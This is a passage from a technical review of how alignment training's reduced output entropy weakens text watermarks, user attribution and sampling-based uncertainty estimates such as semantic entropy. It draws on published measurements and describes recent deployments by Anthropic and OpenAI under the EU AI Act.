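where α is the false-positive rate and β is the share of marked texts that the detector misses. The result assumes that the tokens are independent draws from one distribution, that h is well below 1 nat and that both error rates are under 10%. It also leaves out a factor that depends on the size of the vocabulary.

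The logarithm arises because low-entropy text can, by chance, contain only the most likely token at every step. If one token has a probability of 99% at each step and the rest share 1%, the entropy is at least 0.056 nats per token. The chance that the model has produced only the most likely token is still 37% after 100 tokens, and it takes about 460 tokens for that chance to fall to 1%. No watermark can mark such text without changing the model's behaviour. In general, when the entropy is h nats per token, the chance of producing any other token can be as low as about h/ln(1/h) at each step, so it can take about (1/h) × ln(1/h) tokens for one to appear.

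A fivefold loss of entropy therefore costs much less at the optimum than under simple scoring:

| Entropy per token, in nats | Simple scoring, 1/h² | Optimum, (1/h) ln(1/h) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 → 0.04 | 25 times as much text | 10 times |
| 0.1 → 0.02 | 25 times | 8.5 times |
| 0.01 → 0.002 | 25 times | 6.7 times |

The optimum is hard to reach in practice. Huang and colleagues' most powerful scheme needs a detector with access to the model and the prompt, which a school checking an essay does not have. They also prove that a detector without that access can achieve the same growth rate, but the proof gives no way to build such a scheme. Real text also violates the independence assumption, because each token depends on the ones before it.

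Measurements on Llama 2 7B-chat, an aligned model, show the effect of falling entropy directly. Piet, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023), in *MARKMYWORDS*, had the model write book reports, stories and fake news at several temperatures, and recorded how many tokens each watermark needed at a false-positive rate of 2%. Huang and colleagues ran their own scheme on the same benchmark, with a detector that knew the model:

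| Scheme | T = 1 | T = 0.7 | T = 0.3 | T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | 93 | 190 | 890 | impossible |
| Huang and colleagues' | 15 | 24 | 60.5 | impossible |
| Green list | 136 | 77 | 63 | 65 |

As the temperature fell from 1 to 0.3, the requirement grew almost tenfold for the Gumbel scheme and fourfold for Huang and colleagues' scheme. At a temperature of 0, the model always returns the same reply, so no distortion-free scheme can work.

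The green list still worked at a temperature of 0, because adding δ to the logits of green tokens can make a green token the most likely one when a red token's logit is only slightly higher. The scheme therefore needs steps where several tokens have similar logits, but it doesn't strictly need randomness in the output. Alignment training can remove those steps too. Some instruction-tuned models have a logit gap of 14 nats between options that should be equally likely, which a δ of 2 could not overcome.

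### Undetectable watermarks and edited text

Some watermarks are undetectable, which is a stronger property than being distortion-free for a single output. Nobody without the key can feasibly distinguish the marked model from the original, even after many queries. The scheme by Christ and colleagues waits until the reply has accumulated enough surprisal, then uses the text so far and the key to steer the remaining tokens. It can handle very low entropy per token, but only if a long enough stretch of the reply stays completely unchanged, so replacing a word in every sentence would defeat it.

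Christ and Gunn's pseudorandom codes can survive such changes. A pseudorandom code is an error-correcting code whose codewords look like random bits to anyone without the key. The watermark nudges the text towards a codeword, which the detector can recognise even if many bits are wrong. Predictable tokens add errors because they match their bits only by chance. *Watermarking Language Models with Error Correcting Codes* (2024) proves upper and lower limits on the share of wrong bits in a related scheme, for a binary vocabulary. Both limits fall as average Shannon entropy rises.

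Ordinary vocabularies make this harder. Each token in a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 16 bits to write in binary, so if a token has one bit of entropy, most of its 16 bits are predictable. Replacing one word also changes a whole block of bits. Existing code-based schemes therefore needed either more entropy per token as the vocabulary grew or advance knowledge of how often the model uses each token.

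Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*, remove this requirement by assigning each token a single random bit. Their scheme generates text in four steps:

1. Draw a codeword from the pseudorandom code.
2. At each position, sample two tokens independently from the model's probabilities.
3. If the tokens' assigned bits differ, keep the token whose bit matches the codeword's bit at that position.
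4. If the bits are the same, keep either token at random.

The codeword's bits look random, so this choice looks like a coin toss between two ordinary samples, and the model's probabilities seem unchanged. The detector converts stretches of the text into bits and checks whether any stretch decodes.

The steering step works like one match in SynthID's tournament, and the chance that a token matches its bit follows the same formula, 1/2 + (1 − Σp²)/4. This chance is 62.5% for a token drawn from two equally likely options and 50% for a token with probability 1. A code that tolerates almost 50% errors can still recover the mark if enough tokens are slightly more likely than not to match their bits.

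The guarantee requires a long enough stretch of text in which some constant fraction of the tokens have at least one bit of surprisal, meaning a probability of 1/2 or less. The size of the vocabulary doesn't matter. The watermark then survives if an attacker replaces almost half the tokens, provided that the positions are random and the attacker fixes the replacement rules, such as a list of synonyms, in advance.

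The proof also assumes that it is very hard to recover secret bits from many random sums of them when some of the sums are wrong, a problem called learning parity with noise. Withstanding other kinds of editing requires more assumptions. To survive random deletions, the scheme needs either a type of code that nobody has built or prompts for which the errors fall at random, which Mazor and colleagues themselves consider rather unrealistic for natural language. Another version withstands a small fraction of deliberately chosen insertions and deletions, under a less standard assumption.

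The constant fraction can be small, but the smaller it is, the more errors the code must be able to correct. Suppose 20% of tokens have a bit of surprisal and an editor randomly replaces 40% of the text. The theorem, as Mazor and colleagues state it, then requires a code that can correct errors in about 49.9% of its bits. Such a code could be very long. The result shows that low entropy in an aligned model does not rule out a robust, undetectable watermark, but the watermark might not fit in a typical chatbot reply.

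### Tracing a text to one user

A provider may also want to know which of its users generated a text. It can give every user a separate key, but then the detector has to rule out all the other keys. Li and colleagues, who measured the gap between Shannon and collision entropy in small models, prove how much text this takes. For N users, the length grows as

n ≈ ln N / h

where h is the Shannon entropy rate in nats per token.

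Their proof uses a scheme in which each user's key fixes where every dart lands, in the dart comparison from earlier. Given the model's probabilities, each key then determines one complete text. An innocent user's key produces the text under investigation with a probability equal to that text's own probability, p(x). If a is the acceptable chance of accusing any innocent user, the decoder names a user only when

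−ln p(x) > ln(N/a)

Each innocent user's risk is then below a/N, whatever the length of the text. A typical text gains h nats of surprisal per token, so it passes the threshold after about ln(N/a)/h tokens. With a million users and a = 5%, that is about 17 tokens at 1 nat per token and 84 tokens at 0.2 nats, so a fivefold loss of entropy requires only five times as much text.

These lengths can be shorter than the Gumbel scheme needs just to detect a mark, because the attribution decoder has far more information. The theorem assumes that the decoder knows the model's probabilities and every user's key, that the keys are independent, that the watermark is distortion-free and that nobody has edited the text. It also assumes that the statistics of the text stay the same throughout and that one long text is representative of all texts. A chatbot that sometimes recites memorised passages breaks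 the last assumption, and users who receive those passages may remain untraceable at any length. Whether attribution at this rate can survive editing is an open question.

An obvious alternative is to accept any key that reproduces the text, and to wait until chance matches become rare. For independent draws, the expected number of innocent keys that match is

(N − 1) × exp(−n × h₂)

where h₂ is the collision entropy per token, also in nats. This number falls below one only after about ln N / h₂ tokens. For a coin that lands heads one time in ten and 2³² users (about 4.3 billion), that is 112 tosses, compared with 68 by the Shannon formula. In the small language models that Li and colleagues measured, counting matches would likewise demand about 1.6 times as much text as necessary.

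The count is too pessimistic because a few unusually predictable texts, which many keys reproduce, dominate the average. The surprisal threshold avoids this problem by excluding those texts from attribution, so no user is named for them. In Li and colleagues' simulations without the threshold, a given innocent user was accused ten to ten thousand times too often.

Li and colleagues also tested attribution with a green-list watermark on GPT-2. Detection became almost certain by about 28 tokens, regardless of the number of users. Naming the right user half the time took 16 tokens with 256 users and 61 tokens with 268 million. With many users, a text can therefore be long enough to identify as the model's but too short to trace to the user who requested it.

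### Which entropy each guarantee needs

*LLM Watermarking Using Mixtures and Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2025) proves another guarantee that depends on min-entropy. Its scheme works when the average of 1 − p is large enough, where p is the probability of the most likely token at each step. This condition is conservative, requiring more than 14,000 tokens if p is 0.5 at every step and the false-positive rate is 1%.

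| Guarantee | What it depends on | Growth in the text needed |
|---|---|---|
| Green-list detection | Average spike entropy | Inverse square of the signal per token |
| Gumbel detection | Shannon entropy, h | 1/h² |
| Tournament detection, one layer | Collision entropy, through 1 − Σp² | 1/(1 − Σp²)² |
| Mixture-scheme detection | Probability of the most likely token, p | 1/(1 − p)² |
| Best possible distortion-free detection | Shannon entropy | (1/h) ln(1/h) |
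| Undetectable mark in unedited text | Surprisal of the actual text | Until the total reaches a threshold |
| Undetectable mark in edited text (Mazor and colleagues) | Share of tokens with at least one bit of surprisal | Depends on the code |
| Naming one of N users in unedited text | Shannon entropy | ln N / h |

Most measurements of alignment training use the branching factor, which reflects Shannon entropy. They can roughly predict the effect on the Gumbel scheme and on attribution, but are much less useful for the green list and SynthID, which depend mainly on how often the model samples its most likely token. Predicting the effect on these two watermarks would require measuring collision or spike entropy for a base model and its aligned version, at the sampling settings people use.

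## Watermark detection on aligned models in use

Researchers put the same green-list watermark on Llama 2 and on Vicuna, an aligned model built from it. Detection worked almost equally well for both on web text, but clearly worse for Vicuna on mathematics and factual questions. A rough calculation from those results suggests that alignment more than doubled the amount of text the detector needed for such questions. Switching from web text to questions had at least as large an effect. Editing can weaken detection more than either. OpenAI's detector finds its watermark in only 17% of passages after someone replaces a quarter of the words with synonyms.

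### The same watermark on a base and an aligned model

In *WatME*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023) tested several watermarks on Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-v1.5-7B. Vicuna's developers made it by supervised fine-tuning on shared ChatGPT conversations, so the comparison does not cover preference training. Both models continued web pages, solved school mathematics problems and answered TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions. The table gives the detector's AUROC on the base model, then on the aligned one.

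| Watermark | Web text | Mathematics | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 0.97 → 0.97 | 0.89 → 0.79 | 0.84 → 0.74 |
| Green list that never changes | 0.96 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.80 | 0.96 → 0.88 |
| Variant of the Gumbel scheme | 0.94 → 0.86 | 0.91 → 0.71 | 0.49 → 0.46 |

On TruthfulQA, the Gumbel variant did no better than guessing for either model, which Chen and colleagues link to the short answers. They also found markedly lower entropy per token in the aligned model's answers on mathematics and TruthfulQA, and suggest this explains its weaker watermarks. A difference in answer length could also explain part of the gap.

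The AUROC can be converted into a rough estimate of how much text a detector needs. Suppose the scores of marked and unmarked texts follow bell curves of equal width, with averages d standard deviations apart. Then

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. On mathematics, the green list's AUROC of 0.889 for Llama corresponds to d = 1.72, and 0.787 for Vicuna corresponds to d = 1.13. Because d grows with the square root of the length, the detector would need (1.72/1.13)², or about 2.3 times as much text from Vicuna to do equally well.

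| Change | Green list | Gumbel variant |
|---|---|---|
| Base to aligned, on web text | 1.1 times as much text | 2.1 times |
| Base to aligned, on mathematics | 2.3 | 6.1 |
| Base to aligned, on TruthfulQA | 2.4 | no detection |
| Web text to mathematics, base model | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Web text to TruthfulQA, base model | 3.7 | no detection |

For the green list, the type of text mattered at least as much as alignment, and the two effects multiply. Detecting the watermark took nearly six times as much text in Vicuna's mathematics answers as in Llama's web pages. For the Gumbel variant, alignment mattered more, but that result is less reliable because the watermark raised the perplexity of Llama's web text from about 5 to 40. A distortion-free watermark should not do this at fixed sampling settings, so the marked and unmarked texts may have been generated with different settings.

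The rule from the previous section predicts more than a sixfold increase for a newer pair of models. Cheng and colleagues' branching factors for Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics imply that detection would need about 16 times as much text after instruction tuning. Vicuna was trained much more lightly than current chatbots, so its results may understate the effect of alignment on them.

### Predictable prompts and combined detectors

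Bahri and Wieting, of Google DeepMind, measured how watermark detection varies with the entropy of the prompt. They used the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, estimated each prompt's entropy from four unwatermarked replies, and divided the prompts into fifths by entropy. In the main test, the detectors used 100 tokens of each text. Half the texts were watermarked replies and half were human answers to the same prompts, so guessing would be right half the time. Detection was about 10 percentage points less accurate on the fifth with the least entropy than on the fifth with the most.

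Bahri and Wieting then added evidence that doesn't depend on the watermark. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to distinguish one model's unmarked replies from human answers and from another model's replies. A logistic regression, which adds up weighted scores and converts the total into a probability, combined this classifier with the watermark detector. On the lowest-entropy fifth, accuracy rose from 75% to over 95%. The results for Gemma on all prompts were:

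| Watermark | Watermark alone | Classifier alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | 90.4% | 86.0% | 98.3% |
| Green list, δ = 2 | 80.6% | 85.1% | 96.7% |
| Green list, δ = 0.5 | 58.0% | 85.9% | 96.2% |

The last row suggests that not all of the improvement comes from the watermark. If the two scores were independent and followed bell curves, the best combination of a 58% detector and an 86% detector would be right only about 86% of the time. The rest of the gain probably comes from a better decision threshold, since Bahri and Wieting set every threshold on one collection of prompts and tested it on another. For the Gumbel watermark, the same calculation predicts about 95%, so most of that gain is what combining two useful sources of evidence should produce.

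A provider can check the watermark first, which takes little computation, and run the classifier only when the watermark score is inconclusive. This saved 20% to 40% of the classifier's computation for most of the watermarks.

The study shows that a watermark is weaker on predictable prompts, but it can't show how much of the weakness comes from alignment, because it includes no base model. It also leaves out the hardest cases, short replies to such prompts, because Bahri and Wieting prevented the models from ending a reply before 250 tokens. A chatbot would normally answer a question about Mount Whitney in a sentence or two.

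Tests on other aligned models also detected watermarks, but with error rates too high to justify accusing anyone. In *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025), the green-list detector missed 6.5% of watermarked replies from an 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model and wrongly flagged 5.9% of unwatermarked texts. For Phi-3-mini, a smaller aligned model, both error rates were about 10%.

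### The EU's marking rule and the first deployments

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has required providers to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way, so that software can detect their artificial origin. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. In June, the European Commission published a Code of Practice on how to meet the requirement. The Code makes imperceptible watermarks a basic requirement and notes that plain text can't carry metadata as an image file can, according to *给ChatGPT打水印的人，是「统计学诺奖」得主苏炜杰* (2026), an account of OpenAI's watermark by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

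The Code excludes texts of fewer than 200 tokens, according to the United Nations University (UNU). This removes many of the replies in which a watermark would be too weak to find, but length is only a rough guide to entropy. The limit is the same for stories and program code, although the aligned Gemma's stories have about twenty times as much entropy as its code of the same length.

Anthropic announced in August that future Claude models would use a version of SynthID-Text, Google's tournament watermark. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that the company is marking text worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the watermark to one region. The company also plans to add the watermark to older models and offer a detection service.

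Anthropic acknowledges that the mark is sparser in factual passages and code. After "2 + 2 =", only one next token is sensible, so the watermark can't affect the choice. The mark is also sparse when Claude corrects only the grammar of someone else's essay, because nearly all the words are still the writer's. Anthropic attributes this to the text and does not mention alignment training. The Next Web (2026) reported in August that the company had published no false-positive or false-negative rates, so outsiders can't yet tell how often Claude's mark is detectable.

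OpenAI announced a text watermark, textGrain, on 5 October. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. The company said it would mark eligible ChatGPT and Codex output in the EU within weeks, and that developers anywhere could switch the watermark on for some models. Only approved researchers and expert organisations can apply to use the detector. Xiang Li, the first author of the textGrain report, said in an interview for 樊 (2026), *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, that access is restricted partly because someone with unlimited access could keep rewriting a text until the detector stopped flagging it.

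### How often OpenAI's detector works

OpenAI set its watermark detector's target false-positive rate at 1%. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, for text about psychology, the detection rate is about 80% for 200-token passages and 95% for 400-token passages. OpenAI says the rates for mathematics are substantially lower. These results come from finished products, with no base model for comparison, so they don't show how alignment training affected detection.

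Suppose a school checks 10,000 essays of 200 tokens, of which 500 are unedited ChatGPT text. The detector would catch about 400 of these but also flag about 95 essays that students wrote themselves. Nearly one flag in five would be wrong, even though the watermark works well on this subject.

Editing weakens detection much further. 樊 reports that, in the editing test, the detector found the mark in 92% of unedited 400-token passages, in 66% after synonyms replaced 10% of the words, and in 17% after they replaced 25%. If the scores follow bell curves, the watermark's signal fell to about 73% of its original strength with 10% of the words replaced and 37% with 25% replaced, so a detector would need about 1.9 and 7.4 times as much text to compensate. By this rough measure, replacing a quarter of the words weakened the signal more than the change from Llama to Vicuna did for either watermark.

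Changing a word affects the scores of the tokens just after it as well as its own, because the seed for each token depends on the tokens before it. If the seed used the two preceding tokens, a score would survive only if three tokens in a row were unchanged. With 10% of tokens changed at random, 0.9³ or 73% of the scores would survive, and with 25% changed, 42% would. These figures are close to the estimates for textGrain. The calculation does not involve the model's entropy, so editing would damage the watermark in a base model's text too, although alignment leaves less signal to begin with.

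### The entropy budget and what it allows

With textGrain, OpenAI can set how much of the model's randomness the secret key controls. Li gives a simplified example in which "warm" and "cold" are equally likely to be the next word. Half of the possible keys raise the probability of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. The average over all keys is still 50%, but anyone who knows the key can better predict the next word.

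The original choice has 1 bit of entropy, and a choice at 70% and 30% has 0.88, so the key has removed 12% of the entropy. The entropy budget, β, limits this share. A budget of 0 would leave no watermark. Raising the budget strengthens the signal but reduces variety when the same prompt is repeated. As 机器之心 points out, the limit applies to the average over keys, so a particular key may remove more or less at a given token.

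Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal2*, a paper on Meta's watermark, prove that no distortion-free watermark can provide more evidence per token than the entropy its key removes. This makes it possible to work out when even a perfect detector must fail. To catch a share t of marked texts at a false-positive rate α, a detector needs at least

t × ln(t/α) + (1 − t) × ln((1 − t)/(1 − α))

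nats of evidence on average. Catching 80% at a false-positive rate of 1% takes about 3.2 nats.

Applied to Cheng and colleagues' figures for Gemma, with the 12% from Li's example, this gives very different answers for stories and code:

| 200 tokens from Gemma | Total entropy, in nats | Most evidence available at a 12% budget |
|---|---|---|
| Story, aligned model | 154 | 18 |
| Code, base model | 235 | 28 |
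| Code, aligned model | 8 | 0.9 |

The aligned model's stories have far more entropy than the minimum, so alignment does not rule out reliable detection in stories. Its code has too little. At a 12% budget, no detector could catch more than about a third of the code passages, and catching 80% would require the key to take at least 41% of the entropy. The base model's code would have provided ample evidence. Alignment training alone can therefore make a watermark in code too weak to detect reliably, at least for a model like Gemma. OpenAI's models and actual budget may differ from this example.

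Part of textGrain's weakness on predictable text also comes from its design. To save computation, it sorts the vocabulary into a few blocks. The key shifts probability between these blocks using a limited number of patterns, called columns. In *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026) analyse what happens as text becomes more predictable. They measure uncertainty by Δ, the probability that the next token is not the most likely one.

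In unedited text, the Gumbel scheme is detectable in principle if the number of tokens grows somewhat faster than 1/Δ. With a fixed number of columns and a fixed budget, textGrain needs the number of tokens to grow faster than 1/Δ². So if alignment training cut Δ to a fifth, textGrain would need roughly 25 times as much text, compared with 5 times for the Gumbel scheme with the best possible detector. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee constructed another scheme that removes the same amount of entropy and remains detectable where textGrain does not. They conclude that the limited number of columns causes the problem and that more columns would reduce it. Their results describe how the amount of text needed grows when texts are very long, and do not predict the detection rate for a particular essay.

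In practice, textGrain did about as well as its competitors on ordinary explanations. Sander and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B, an open aligned model, answer questions that call for a simple explanation, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.95. They adjusted the watermarks to leave the same amount of variety in repeated answers, then measured detection on 200 tokens at a false-positive rate of 0.1%:

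| Watermark | Ordinary generation | With speculative decoding |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 89% | 50% |
| textGrain | 89% | 67% |
| TextSeal, Meta's earlier watermark | 81% | 71% |
| TextSeal2 | 91% | 89% |

These rates are good evidence that an aligned model's replies of ordinary length can carry a useful watermark, at a false-positive rate one-tenth of OpenAI's target.

The right-hand column shows a loss caused by speculative decoding, not alignment. Speculative decoding speeds up a large model by letting a small one draft several tokens at a time. The large model checks the draft and replaces the first token it rejects. In these tests, such replacements made up about a third of the text, and many watermarking schemes mark them with a different key or not at all. As a result, detection for SynthID-Text fell from 89% to 50%. OpenAI's own method of combining textGrain with speculative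 decoding reached 84%, but produced 5% fewer tokens per round of drafting. TextSeal2 keeps the same keys for the replacements without slowing generation, so better engineering can recover most of this loss.

### Giving predictable tokens less weight

A simple detector weights every token equally, although a nearly certain token provides almost no evidence. Suppose only a fraction f of the n tokens are uncertain enough to provide evidence, and each of these adds an average signal s. The total signal is f × n × s. Counting all n tokens gives random variation of about √n, while counting only the informative ones reduces it to about √(f × n) without changing the signal. The score therefore becomes 1/√f times as strong, and the detector needs only a fraction f as much text to reach the same score.

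If one token in five carries the whole watermark, a detector that ignores the other four needs only a fifth as much text. This could help with aligned models in particular, whose replies often consist of a few open choices among many predictable tokens. It doesn't help when the text has no open choices, or when every token has the same small amount of entropy.

Developers can apply this idea when they generate text or when they check it for a watermark. Lee and colleagues, reviewed by Bahri and Wieting, adapted the green list for code by marking only the steps with enough entropy, so the watermark does not alter the parts of a program that must be exact. *An Entropy-based Text Watermarking Detection Method* (2024) instead weights tokens by entropy during detection, an option Meta's TextSeal also offers.

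A detector doesn't have the prompt, so it can't calculate the model's original probabilities. TextSeal estimates them by running another language model on the text. The estimate will sometimes be wrong, for example when the prompt asked the model to repeat an unusual sentence. Such mistakes make the watermark harder to find, but they should not cause more false positives, because the weights depend on the text and not on the secret key. The TextOrca detector also weights tokens by probability, and Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* reports 91% to 95% detection at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

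Chen and colleagues designed WatME to make better use of the choices that remain. Splitting the vocabulary at random can put both "ocean" and "sea" on the red list, leaving the model without a suitable word. WatME splits synonyms between the red and green lists, so that at least one is green. For Vicuna's mathematics answers, WatME with a dictionary of synonyms raised accuracy from 13.9% to 14.8% and the watermark's AUROC from 0.79 to 0.80, a very small gain. It helped more against paraphrasing. After another model paraphrased Llama's mathematics answers, AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 with the random green list and from 0.96 to 0.91 with WatME.

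### Marking text by rephrasing it

A provider can also watermark a finished text by having a language model rewrite it with the watermark switched on. Translation already works this way. Anthropic explains that a translation by Claude carries the watermark even if a person wrote the original, because Claude chose every word of the translation.

Rephrasing can recover some of the variety that alignment training removed. A good paraphrase uses only the entropy in the wording and keeps the meaning fixed. The provider can rewrite the answer with a different model whose wording is more varied than that of the aligned model. It could also raise the temperature only for the rewriting, so that the content of the answer still comes from the original model.

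The method requires a second round of generation and may introduce mistakes. It is also least useful where watermarks are weakest, because a model can rephrase an essay freely but can't replace the digits in a calculation or the commands in a program with synonyms. It can reword comments and rename variables in code, although changing a name in one place can break the program elsewhere.

Anyone who wants to remove a watermark can have an unmarked model paraphrase the text. When Bahri and Wieting had Gemini 1.5 Pro paraphrase watermarked replies, the accuracy of watermark detection fell almost to chance. Detectors that don't use a watermark were still right about 70% to 80% of the time.

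### Detection without a watermark

The loss of variety that weakens a watermark may make aligned text easier to recognise by other means. One approach measures how probable a text is under a language model, since models tend to choose more predictable words than people do. The difference can be large. G. and Lindsey found that the aligned Llama's entropy was far lower on its own chat replies than on ordinary web text. A detector won't measure the full difference, because it usually has neither the prompt nor the conversation markers, but part of the difference may be enough to identify the text.

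In Bahri and Wieting's tests on Gemma, a detector that used only the probability of the text was right 91.7% of the time, compared with 90.4% for the Gumbel watermark. Binoculars, which compares the probabilities from two language models, reached 93.1%. Probability-based detectors have a different weakness from watermarks. They failed completely when the researchers replaced some of the tokens with random ones, because a single implausible word can make a whole passage look unlike a model's writing. The trained classifier was largely unaffected.

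The trained classifier was about equally accurate at every level of prompt entropy, so it helped the watermark most on predictable prompts, where the watermark was weaker. The probability-based detector was also weaker on those prompts, probably because people give predictable answers too when a question has one obvious answer, which makes their text look like the model's. Low entropy should help such a detector only when the model's answers vary less than people's would on the same prompt, as when it keeps writing stories about the same few subjects.

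Commercial detectors have improved greatly since 2023, when OpenAI released a classifier that identified only 26% of AI-written text in a difficult test (*New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text*, 2023). The company withdrew it after six months. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared four detectors on texts of different subjects and lengths from several AI models. Pangram, a commercial detector, had false-positive and false-negative rates close to zero. Its performance largely held up on passages of fewer than 50 words and on text that other software had altered to seem more human.

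On short passages, such a detector could therefore be more useful than a watermark, which has very few choices to work with at that length. But these results don't prove that alignment training makes the text recognisable. Anthropic mentions habits such as overuse of the word "quietly" and of certain sentence patterns, and a detector can learn these whether or not the model's overall entropy is low. Testing the explanation would require training the same kind of classifier on a base model and on its aligned version, then comparing their error rates on the same prompts. Bahri and Wieting used their classifier only on instruction-tuned models.

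## Uncertainty estimates from repeated answers

If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, a method that looks for disagreement will treat the answer as reliable. Liu found that alignment training raised the share of questions with ten matching answers from 1% to 28.5% in one model, but only from 0% to 0.5% in another. Semantic entropy barely detected errors in that study, but alignment training is probably not the main reason, because semantic entropy is also close to guessing on the same question set with GPT-2, which had no alignment training.

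### Three ways to compare answers

The simplest method is self-consistency. Software asks the model the same question several times and extracts the final answer from each reply. The most common answer becomes the model's answer, and its share of the replies becomes the confidence. If six of ten replies give KRAS G12C as the target of sotorasib, three give G12D and one gives G12V, the result is G12C with 60% confidence.

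Counting only works for short answers, but SelfCheckGPT handles longer text. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the model writes one main reply at temperature 0 and several others at a high temperature. Software then estimates how likely the main reply's wording is, given the word sequences in the others. The idea is that facts the model has learned recur from sample to sample, while invented details change.

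To compute semantic entropy, software samples several replies, usually five or ten, and groups two together if a separate language model classifies each as implying the other. Ten replies make 45 pairs, and checking each pair in both directions takes 90 classifications. The score is the Shannon entropy of the groups, which is 1.30 bits for the ten replies about sotorasib.

Requiring implication in both directions separates "a city in Australia" from "Canberra", but it can also separate replies that give the same answer. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* describes a model that correctly named Canberra as the capital in several replies but added different invented details. A short reply doesn't imply those details, so the replies went into separate groups and semantic entropy reached its maximum. Reducing each reply to its final answer before grouping fixed this.

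With that correction, semantic entropy worked well on school mathematics. With ten samples per problem from a small Gemma model, it detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.871, compared with 0.647 for the average log-probability of the tokens and 0.649 for the number of steps in the reference solution, a measure of difficulty. In a separate run, five samples did as well as ten, but three did clearly worse.

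On artificial arithmetic problems, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 in one run and 0.87 in another. But a rule based on the length of the numbers and the count of operations did equally well. A high AUROC may therefore reflect only that samples vary more on obviously hard questions.

### When all the answers agree

If a model's most likely answer has a probability of 95% on each of 1,000 questions, ten samples per question will all agree on about 600 of them. Semantic entropy will be zero for those 600, whether or not the answers are right. If the model's probabilities matched its accuracy, about 30 of the 600 answers would be wrong, and a user could reasonably trust them. If the model was right on only 70% of the questions, about 180 would be wrong, but their semantic entropy would still be zero.

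Drawing more samples would produce at least one differing answer on nearly every question, since 100 samples all agree only 0.6% of the time. But disagreement would be equally common for right and wrong answers, so the score still couldn't separate them. Sampling detects errors only if a model's wrong answers tend to have lower probabilities than its right ones.

### Unanimous answers before and after alignment

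In Liu's main test, an aligned model gave ten answers of up to 40 tokens to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, at temperature 1. On 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into one group. Any score based on disagreement is zero for all of these questions, so its AUROC on them is 0.5. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.572 on the other questions and 0.548 on the whole set.

The method can still be useful when answers are unanimous, because unanimity can itself indicate that an answer is correct. If unanimous answers were wrong 10% of the time and the others 50% of the time, unanimity alone would give an overall AUROC of 0.71. In Liu's test, unanimity indicated very little, since the reported scores imply that about 43% of the unanimous answers were wrong, compared with about 47% of the rest.

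Drawing more samples would not have helped much. Three samples all agreed on 46% of the questions, and ten all agreed on 40%. If the agreed answers had typically had a probability of 95%, the agreement rate would have fallen by almost a third, so most of them must have had probabilities closer to 1. Raising the temperature to 1.5 also had little effect, lowering the rate from 42% to 38% in a smaller test with five samples per question.

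To see whether alignment training was responsible, Liu used the first 200 questions to compare models at different stages of training. The table gives the single-cluster rate, the share of questions on which all ten answers fell into one group, with the average number of groups in brackets.

| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 1.0% (9.3) | not public | 28.5% (3.6) |
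| Zephyr | 0% (9.3) | 1.5% (8.6) | 4.0% (8.0) |
| Tülu 3 | 0% (9.5) | 0% (9.0) | 0.5% (9.3) |

The effect is large for Qwen and small for the other two. Tülu 3's final model gave more varied answers than its supervised stage did. Liu attributes the collapse to DPO, but in Zephyr, supervised fine-tuning and DPO each reduced the number of groups by about 0.6.

The final Zephyr model kept 66% of the base model's token entropy and 87% of its average entropy over groups of answers. This seems to contradict Liu's further claim that preference training destroys disagreement between answers while leaving most of the entropy per token.

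The study also doesn't show that semantic entropy detected errors better before alignment, because Liu measured error detection only on aligned models. Qwen's base model averaged 94% of the highest possible entropy, and a score that is near its maximum on almost every question can't distinguish reliable answers from unreliable ones either.

Liu, an independent researcher, ran the experiments on one desktop-class computer, using models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per parameter. The more serious weakness is the grouping. The main measure compares the letters in two answers, not their meanings. It merges them if they share at least 40% of all the two-letter sequences that occur in either. The results for one aligned model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, show how much the choice of measure matters:

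| Grouping method | Questions | Single-cluster rate |
|---|---|---|
| Letter overlap of at least 0.4 | 200 | 1% |
| Letter overlap of at least 0.6, 4-bit model | 30 | 63% |
| Letter overlap of at least 0.6, 8-bit model | 30 | 27% |
| Embedding similarity of at least 0.85, Qwen embeddings | 50 | 78% |
| Embedding similarity of at least 0.85, Nomic embeddings | 50 | 92% |

A stricter threshold can only split groups, so it should never raise the rate. The jump from 1% to 63% suggests that the two experiments did not measure letter overlap in the same way. The two sets of embeddings also gave nearly unrelated measures of how varied each question's answers were, with a correlation of 0.03.

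Across all 790 questions, grouping answers by embeddings raised the share of questions whose answers all fell into one cluster from 40% to 79%. Liu takes this as a sign that the main measure understates the problem. But there is no matching figure for a base model, so we can't attribute the 79% to alignment. Embeddings can also group similar answers that contradict each other.

Grouping by mutual implication, the standard method for semantic entropy, put all the answers in a single cluster for only 6% to 9% of the 200 questions, compared with 28.5% for letter overlap. Liu replies that this method splits answers that differ only in their details, as in the Canberra example. Semantic entropy computed from these groups still had an AUROC of about 0.51. More than 90% of the questions showed some disagreement, so unanimous answers can't be the main reason it failed.

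The 40-token limit also inflated the single-cluster rate. On 50 questions, the rate fell from 32% to 10% when Liu raised the limit to 100 tokens, and to 8% at 200 tokens. Part of that drop occurs only because longer answers have more room to differ in wording.

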